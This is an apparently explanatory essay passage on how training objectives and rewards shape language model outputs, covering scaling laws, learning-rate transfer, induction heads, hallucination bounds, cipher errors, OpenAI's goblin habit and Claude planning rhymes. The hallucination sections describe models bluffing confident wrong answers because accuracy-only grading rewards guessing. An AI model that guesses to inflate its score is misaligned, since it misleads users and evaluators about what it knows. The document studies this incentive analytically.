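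The first published constants were wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as the original authors later confirmed, and rounding made the errors worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colors of the points in a graph and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

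With these values, anyone can calculate the loss of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their approach, and of Gopher, an older model that had used about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
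| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

For Chinchilla, the sum is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A loss of 1.97 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. Gopher is four times as large, but it was trained on so little text that its predicted loss is higher. Consistent with this prediction, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

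The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling the model's size within that budget means halving its data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the budget because α and β are nearly equal. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20, which is what Chinchilla used, while the uncorrected ones implied about 70.

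A formula with five fitted constants can still give misleading results. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that different choices in training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Researchers also haven't settled on the form of the equation. On one large collection of training runs, an alternative in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds, though it did little better than the Chinchilla formula on the most distant predictions.

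No one knows why the loss follows a power law, either. Simon and colleagues list several theories, most of them based on structure in the data, but none can robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings before researchers measure them. Biderman and colleagues warn about this situation, in which people can predict a property without understanding what drives it.

Even a perfect scaling law would reveal very little about one output, because the loss it predicts is an average over an enormous number of tokens. Suppose a model's probability for "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" drops from 0.70 to 0.25. Its loss on that token rises from 0.36 to 1.39, but if the test contains a million tokens and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by only about 0.000001. No one could tell from that average that the model now usually gets Australia's capital wrong.

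A smooth average can also hide larger changes. Biderman and colleagues cite research by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who separated the loss by type of example and found that particular skills improved abruptly even though the overall curve was smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other exceptions to smooth improvement, including abilities that appear only in larger models and tasks on which larger models do worse.

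### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Another success of learning mechanics concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low makes it slow. Developers used to look for a good value by trial and error. That is practical for a small network but not for a very large one, and the best value for a small network is often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened the layers of an image classifier from 256 neurons to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network either performed very badly or failed to train.

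They explain the shift with a tiny network that has one input x, one output and n neurons between them. Neuron i has an incoming weight uᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ, so the output is

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)x

The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to the same neuron's incoming weight. One training step therefore adds θuᵢ to vᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. This changes the output by

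θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x

In the usual setup, the incoming weights start with a typical size of 1, so the sum in brackets is about n. The step changes the output by roughly 128θx with 128 neurons and 8,192θx with 8,192 neurons. A step of the right size for the narrow network is 64 times too large for the wide one.

Dividing the learning rate of the outgoing weights by n removes the problem, because the change is then about θx at any width. The complete method, maximal update parametrization (μP), scales the starting weights and learning rates of every layer by suitable factors. The developer then has to find only one base learning rate, and can do so on a small network. In the image classifier, the best base rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

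Yang and colleagues also tested the method by tuning a language model with 40 million weights and copying the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. The method doesn't transfer settings such as dropout, which developers use to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, and it may not be sufficient for fine-tuning on small datasets. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity, and does not fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths.

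Learning-rate transfer is better understood than scaling laws because its factors come from a derivation rather than a fitted curve. But it predicts the setting that gives the lowest average loss, so a developer could use it to tune a chatbot almost perfectly and still not know why the chatbot gives one date for Tolworth's birth instead of another.

Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". To show that meaning is hard to put into equations, they ask readers to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats using only the pixels of an image, and remark that this difficulty is why people invented deep learning. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the steps inside a trained network) to biology, and they expect each field to depend on the other.

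### Evolution and leftover neurons

Naomi Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors, also draws on biology. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing biology with AI and evolution with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on batches of examples). She says most researchers who look inside models want to know how the models work, while she wants to know why they work that way. For example, researchers might find that increasing a neuron's activity makes a model produce more French, but this would not tell them why the model developed that neuron.

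Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, which suggests that the classifier doesn't need them, even though their strong responses make them look necessary. She compares them to vestigial organs, which an animal inherits from its ancestors but no longer needs.

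Studying the training history corrected the mistaken idea that the classifier needs these neurons. But a neuron that a network could do without may still affect its output, and these neurons apparently made the results worse. If a classifier labels a fox as a cat, a leftover neuron that responds to cats might be the reason. Training would explain why the neuron was there, but someone would still have to look inside the network to find out whether it caused the error.

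In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published by The Gradient, Saphra criticizes "just-so stories", appealing explanations of a finished model that ignore how it developed. She also acknowledges that watching training cannot by itself establish causes, which takes experiments, and that some claims don't require knowing how something developed. For example, people knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. She recommends only that anyone who finds something interesting in a finished model check whether it was also there at several earlier points in training.

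### How induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed one mechanism this way in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied how language models continue a pattern that appears earlier in the prompt. If a prompt mentions "Agnes Tolworth" and later contains "Agnes" again, a model can predict "Tolworth" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data.

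Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, do this together. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so if each name is one token, the position of "Tolworth" carries a record that "Agnes" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Agnes", the other head, called an induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the score of "Tolworth" as the next token. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, so at least one part of a trained network has a compact description.

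Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 models at many points in training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a bump appeared in the loss curve. When the researchers altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use earlier text.

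The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, but they describe their evidence in large models as correlational. According to Biderman and colleagues, later research complicated this link, because models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights.

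*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows how Saphra's advice to look at earlier stages can help. The paper describes small two-layer models trained until they solved a pattern-matching task with 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy only to 99.98%. Earlier in training, however, those heads had helped reduce the loss directly. Someone who saw only the finished model would have missed this change in how the network worked.

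Theorists have since begun to explain when induction heads emerge. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified model and task, training explores only 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

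This comes closer than scaling laws do to connecting the training recipe with a particular output. If a model writes "Tolworth" after the second "Agnes", the theory helps explain why training produced a head that could do that, and how the head works helps explain the word. But researchers found such heads by analyzing small models they had already trained, and no one had predicted them from the training code.

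## What the objective and rewards explain about outputs

Some habits of language models are easier to connect with what training rewards than induction heads are. A model trained to predict text will sometimes make up birth dates, even if its training text contains no mistakes. Rewarding a model for playful answers may lead it to overuse a particular word.

### How often a model should invent facts

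*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce them even if its training text contained no mistakes.

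Their proof compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Then build a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is all valid by assumption, and the other half are random errors. The language model can take this test without any extra training. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The result is

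err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is composed. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so wrongly accepting one adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the model accepts an error only if its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the amount added to err_iiv.

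Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects need a different argument. Suppose they make up a share P of the training text, and therefore P/2 of the test. A good predictor gives a total probability of about P to everything it rejects. At most |V| of the rejected statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for no more than |V|/|E| of the total, and errors account for the rest.

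The last term, δ, measures how far the model falls short of being a good predictor in this sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model's total were too low, multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it escapes the bound only because it predicts text very poorly.

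A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text gives a simple check of the bound. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and gets exactly half the test wrong. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

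People also ask about famous people, so the overall rate depends on how many birthdays the model had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of the sample made up of items that occur only once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. For example, a sample might contain ten mentions of birthdays, with Darwin's appearing five times, Marie Curie's three times and two obscure people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so roughly 20% of further mentions would concern someone new.

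If each birthday is random and nothing else in the text reveals it, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of mentions in the training text and s is the share of one-offs. Suppose there are 100 million mentions, of which 20 million are one-offs, so s is 0.20. The next two terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. If δ is zero, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least 18%. With only 10,000 mentions, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

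In simpler terms, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how many others it never saw.

According to the paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between one-offs, calibration and hallucination. The bound also fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times and s is close to zero. But in that case the bound gives no information, so it cannot explain a model that answers "Sydney" a quarter of the time when asked for the capital of Australia.

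Invented references to books, articles and court cases are a more serious gap in the explanation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an earlier form of the bound and concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false versions of facts that appear more than once in the training data. Publications usually appear more than once, because authors and indexes advertise them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation and doesn't predict how often models will invent references.

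The bound also doesn't explain why a model invents one date rather than another. If DeepSeek-V3 swapped 1 January and 15 June in its answers about people born on neither date, its error rate and δ would not change. The model may give 1 January because databases use it as a placeholder, but testing that would require the training data or experiments on the model. The same goes for 14 March 1871, the date the chatbot gave for the invented painter Agnes Tolworth.

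Models make some errors even when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one illustration, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models were given only the candidates' names. In many cases, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so one-off facts cannot account for those mistakes. This result narrows what Kalai and colleagues' bound explains but does not contradict it, because they allow for other causes of error.

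### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The bound applies to models that predict text well, and post-training can change how well a model does this. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. To some extent, developers already use post-training to teach models to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still make things up partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

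Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 60 of the answers. The cautious model says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the bluffing model guesses and gets 4 of them right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the cautious model scores 60 and the bluffing model scores 64. Under this rule, guessing can never lower a score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

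Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The cautious model still scores 60. The bluffing model gets 64 points for its right answers and loses 108 for its 36 wrong ones, which leaves it with −44.

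Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which affects how models rank. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

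The *Nature* article also tests a remedy on four frontier models. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when errors lost one point each, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. It also raised scores when the instructions stated the scoring rule, including a rule with no penalty for errors.

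This shows that a developer who wants high accuracy has a reason to prefer a model that guesses. It is weaker evidence about why any existing model guesses, because the experiment changed the instructions and scoring for finished models, not their training. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train the model on similar rewards or use the scores to choose data, methods and versions. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this throughout a model's development. That is plausible, but a direct test of the effect on guessing would need two training runs that differ only in the reward for "I don't know".

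It is also uncertain whether models respond to the penalty when told about it. The four frontier models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points and without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 did worse than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 points with it.

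The wording of the available replies affected these models' behavior far more than the penalty for a mistake did. Someone who saw only the jump to 91% could easily have concluded that the models were following the scoring rule. Moon also trained a version of Olmo 3 on decisions for particular thresholds, but it did not consistently follow thresholds that were missing from its training. The frontier models may have responded better because of their size, their training or both.

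In the Tolworth case, the grading argument helps explain why the chatbot gave a date rather than "I don't know", but not why it gave that particular date, because grading treats all wrong dates alike. Researchers at Anthropic have traced part of the difference between answering and saying "I don't know" in Claude to a circuit that recognizes known names.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

Next-token prediction can also distort a model's outputs on tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on how likely a sentence is. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13 shifts letters by 13 places, so "coat" becomes "pbng", and another shift of 13 restores it. A short program can decode any message this way, whether or not the message makes sense.

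In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of coded messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. They had expected such a difference because of the problem that training poses, which they divide into the training task, the distribution of the training text and the architecture. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer resembles text that was likely in its training.

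An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the hidden message is "She milked the coat". The model reads the letters "pbng" imperfectly, so they favor "coat" over "goat" by only 20 to 1. The words "She milked the" favor "goat" by 1,000 to 1. Together they favor "goat" by 50 to 1, so the model almost always decodes the message wrongly. If the hidden word had been "goat", the letters and the surrounding words would have agreed. A perfect decoder would get "coat" right, because the letters would rule out "goat" completely.

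The objective therefore predicts which group of messages will be harder, but not the figures of 51% and 13%, or which messages GPT-4 will get right. It explains the successes less well. McCoy and colleagues say that once people recognize these models as next-word predictors, it becomes remarkable that they can do rot-13 at all. Explaining how GPT-4 decoded an unlikely message would require finding the steps it used.

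How often a task appears in text also affects how well a model does it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites work by Prabhakar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on other shifts, even though the arithmetic is the same.

These results come from models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, and reasoning removes some similar errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and reliably found one. Similarly, decoding a cipher one letter at a time should strengthen the evidence from the letters and make the likelihood of the sentence matter less.

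There is little recent evidence on how reasoning models handle ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* tests a method of generating better instructions, using both ordinary and reasoning models. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also improved reasoning in two weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. Those models are far behind the best models of 2026, and results for different shifts cannot replace a comparison of likely and unlikely messages. The figures of 51% and 13% are therefore best treated as historical results.

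A cleaner way to measure a model's preferences is to give it a cipher with no message. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this by giving random letters to small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. All 26 possible shifts are then equally plausible, so the letters can't explain it if a model keeps choosing a shift of 13.

Common associations still mislead newer models on everyday questions. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions with similar traps, the Gemini model was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

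Hu and colleagues think the models make these mistakes because training text often connects short distances with walking. But they built the questions from a dataset of word associations, so they did not directly measure how often these connections appear in the models' training data. All four companies pretrain their models to predict text, so this objective alone cannot explain why one model made ten times as many mistakes as another.

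### The goblins in ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a reward can have much more specific effects. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases ChatGPT had given users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". OpenAI investigated and published its findings in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026).

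OpenAI's staff first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, when they checked ChatGPT's answers after releasing GPT-5.1 and found 175% more uses of "goblin" than before. It grew much worse with GPT-5.4. The staff then saw that goblins were especially common in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting whose system prompt included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Charter97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says creature metaphors under Nerdy rose 3,881.4%, or roughly fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

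Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between their rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response. To find out why, OpenAI examined the rewards from training and then followed the habit into other parts of the system. Its evidence varies in strength:

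| Claim | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins were concentrated in Nerdy | 2.5% of responses, 66.7% of mentions | Correlation |
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | In 76.2% of datasets, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problems without them | Comparison |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Correlation |
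| Later training reinforced the habit | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with creature words | Correlation |
| Retiring Nerdy reduced mentions | Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI withdrew the setting in March | Intervention, without a control group |

Mentions of goblins could have been more common under the Nerdy setting even if the reward had been neutral, because the setting's prompt asks for playfulness and people who choose it may ask different questions.

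The comparison of rewards is better evidence because it holds the problem constant. But it doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" or something that tended to accompany it, such as, perhaps, better jokes. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, but its post doesn't report such a test or give the size of the advantage in points.

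OpenAI reports that the habit spread beyond Nerdy, even though it applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It attributes the spread to transfer, a case of unforeseen generalization, and describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. Some of the model's playful answers mention goblins. Those answers score well, so the model writes more of them. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins even without the reward.

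This explanation fits the evidence, but so would the explanation that another reward favored goblins everywhere. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two. Withdrawing the Nerdy setting did not, because it stopped people from using the prompt but did not change the model's weights.

The post also doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures. Reinforcement learning can turn a small preference into a large one. If each round of training multiplied the odds of a creature word by 1.02, a word that began in one answer in 1,000 would be in about 5% of answers after 200 rounds. But something had to create the initial preference. Mother Jones attributes it to human evaluators who ranked playful answers highly, a detail that does not appear in OpenAI's post. Even if that is right, it explains the playfulness but not the goblins, since a writer could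 also undercut pretension with wordplay or penguins. Perhaps the model already used goblins in its more playful answers, and the reward amplified that habit.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because OpenAI has not published the rewards, the training samples or the audit. The account is more believable because it is slightly embarrassing for OpenAI, but the company is still describing its own product.

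OpenAI says it removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins at a higher rate than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore used the instructions for its coding tool, Codex, to tell the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. This changed only the prompt, so the habit remained in the weights. OpenAI's post includes a command that removes the instruction.

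The account ends with GPT-5.5, so it contains no results for a model trained after the fix. If goblins became rare in later models without a special instruction, that would support OpenAI's explanation, although OpenAI made both changes at once and could not tell which one had worked. The company does not appear to have published results for later models.

Even if every step of the explanation is correct, it applies to any particular mention of a goblin only with some probability. A 175% rise means 275 mentions for every 100 before. If GPT-5.1 caused the whole rise, about 64% of the later mentions would not have occurred without it, but no one can identify them by reading them. A goblin in an answer about a fantasy game would probably have been there anyway. The reward probably contributed to the goblin in the answer about ovens, but it doesn't explain why the model compared ovens to goblins.

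## What an objective does not show about the model trained on it

A reward for playful answers helps explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often, but two conclusions that people draw about what a model is don't follow from its objective alone. One is that a model trained to predict the next word does nothing but predict words, so no reasoning or understanding goes into what it writes. The other is that a model must be trying to get whatever its training rewarded. Both arguments have stronger versions that are harder to answer.

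### Form without meaning

The next-word argument has three steps:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next word.
2. Predicting words is therefore all the model does.
3. Predicting words takes no reasoning or understanding, so the model's outputs involve none.

The linguist Emily Bender is a prominent critic of claims that language models understand language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on, because it gets only the form.

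They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the speakers. But it has never seen anything on the islands. When a bear attacks the other speaker and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to and cannot help.

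In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the slogan for the view. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a later critique, quotes their description of a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms".

Bender restated the argument in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. In one of her examples, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." A needs more than the words to work out what B meant. Bender says that comparing children with language models is misleading because children learn language through rich social interaction.

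This version depends more on the data than on the objective. It would apply equally to a network trained on a different objective, as long as the network received only text.

It has also led to at least one bad prediction. As a commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out, Bender and Koller claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". In the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, then trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Bender could reply that a model can add without knowing what numbers are. But if a model can give the right answer with or without understanding numbers, its lack of understanding doesn't explain the answer.

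### Extra layers

The first step of the argument is incomplete because post-training adds other objectives. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that predicting the next token doesn't in itself favor truthful, useful or inoffensive text, and that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make up for this.

Post-training usually adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, so no untouched token predictor remains underneath. It is therefore misleading to say that fine-tuning and human feedback are only extra layers on top of a machine that basically predicts tokens, a common response described in Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Post-training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.7 for "Canberra" estimates how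 often that word would come next in text like the training data. After reinforcement learning, it is only the probability that the model will write "Canberra", and there may be no body of text in which the word comes next 70% of the time.

Post-training also complicates Bender's argument, which she and Koller limited to systems that learn from form alone. A reward that depends on whether a program runs correctly carries some information about what the code does, and developers now train many models on images as well as text. No one has established how much a network can learn about meaning from these rewards and images. A reward is a single number, and a human rater's score may reflect only whether the answer sounded right.

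But the next-word argument would have a problem even if post-training didn't exist. GPT-3 could already add.

### What "predicting" leaves open

Suppose a training document contains "48 times 17 is 816". A network could predict "816" because it has memorized that sentence, or because it has learned to multiply. If both methods give "816" the same probability, the loss is the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point against the deflationary view, which holds that models rely on superficial statistics or a collection of shallow heuristics. Models might work that way, but the training objective doesn't show whether they do.

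Evolution is a useful comparison for training. Natural selection favored organisms that reproduced, and some of their descendants write music and use contraception. It would be absurd to conclude from what selection favored that people only reproduce and that no reasoning goes into what they say. Alexander goes further and argues that a person predicts the next piece of sensory data at the same level of description at which an AI predicts tokens. His argument relies on a contested theory of the brain, but the comparison with reproduction doesn't.

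The comparison shows only that the inference is invalid. Evolution also produced bacteria, which reproduce successfully without reasoning, so someone who knew only that selection favored reproduction couldn't tell whether a given organism reasons.

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity because it can be described in less abstract, more deflationary terms. They compare this to claiming that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Such an argument is valid only if there is also evidence that a system of that kind is inherently incapable of having the capacity.

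Millière and Buckner don't assume that models pass this test. Their null hypothesis is that language models are Blockheads, and they look for evidence against it. A Blockhead, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies its programmers prepared in advance. "Next-token predictor" could equally describe a Blockhead that prints its stored replies one word at a time or a network that works out its answers.

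Some people accept the description of LLMs as next-token predictors but not the conclusion drawn from it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who finds it remarkable that "next-token prediction is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems".

The best reply to Millière and Buckner is to supply the evidence they ask for. Bender and Koller tried to do so with a thought experiment, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) does so with a puzzle. In the puzzle, several paths lead out from a central point. The network reads a shuffled list of the links between points and the name of the point at the end of one path, then has to write the route from the center to that point.

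During training, the network is given the correct route so far each time it predicts the next point. Once it is on an arm, it can get every remaining point right by following the only link onward. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the networks in the experiment never learned to do that. With five arms, they would choose the right one about one time in five. The same kind of network could learn to write the route backwards, from the goal to the center, so the architecture did not cause the failure.

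An objective can therefore prevent a network from learning something, at least with a particular method of training. But the researchers had to discover this by experiment, and the result covers only one kind of puzzle. The paper also cites findings that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps.

Even as a description, "it predicts the next word" explains little about a particular output. Grzankowski discusses one case about baseball and another about baking. The model predicts the next token in both, so prediction alone doesn't explain why its continuations differ. It also doesn't explain why models have different tendencies. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that three models with different training behaved differently in its experiment, although all three produced text by predicting tokens.

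### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether a model that only ever picks the next word can plan a sentence. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

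The researchers expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. Their method breaks the network's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers tested whether these features mattered by changing them while the model was running. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model worded the line differently, in a way that suited "habit". The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the original line, apparently because a comparison was a natural way to lead up to "rabbit".

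The researchers could also insert a word by switching on its feature at the line break. For a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the feature for "green" switched on, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", changing the whole line to lead up to the new word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried the same kind of change at other tokens, but it affected the final word only at the line break.

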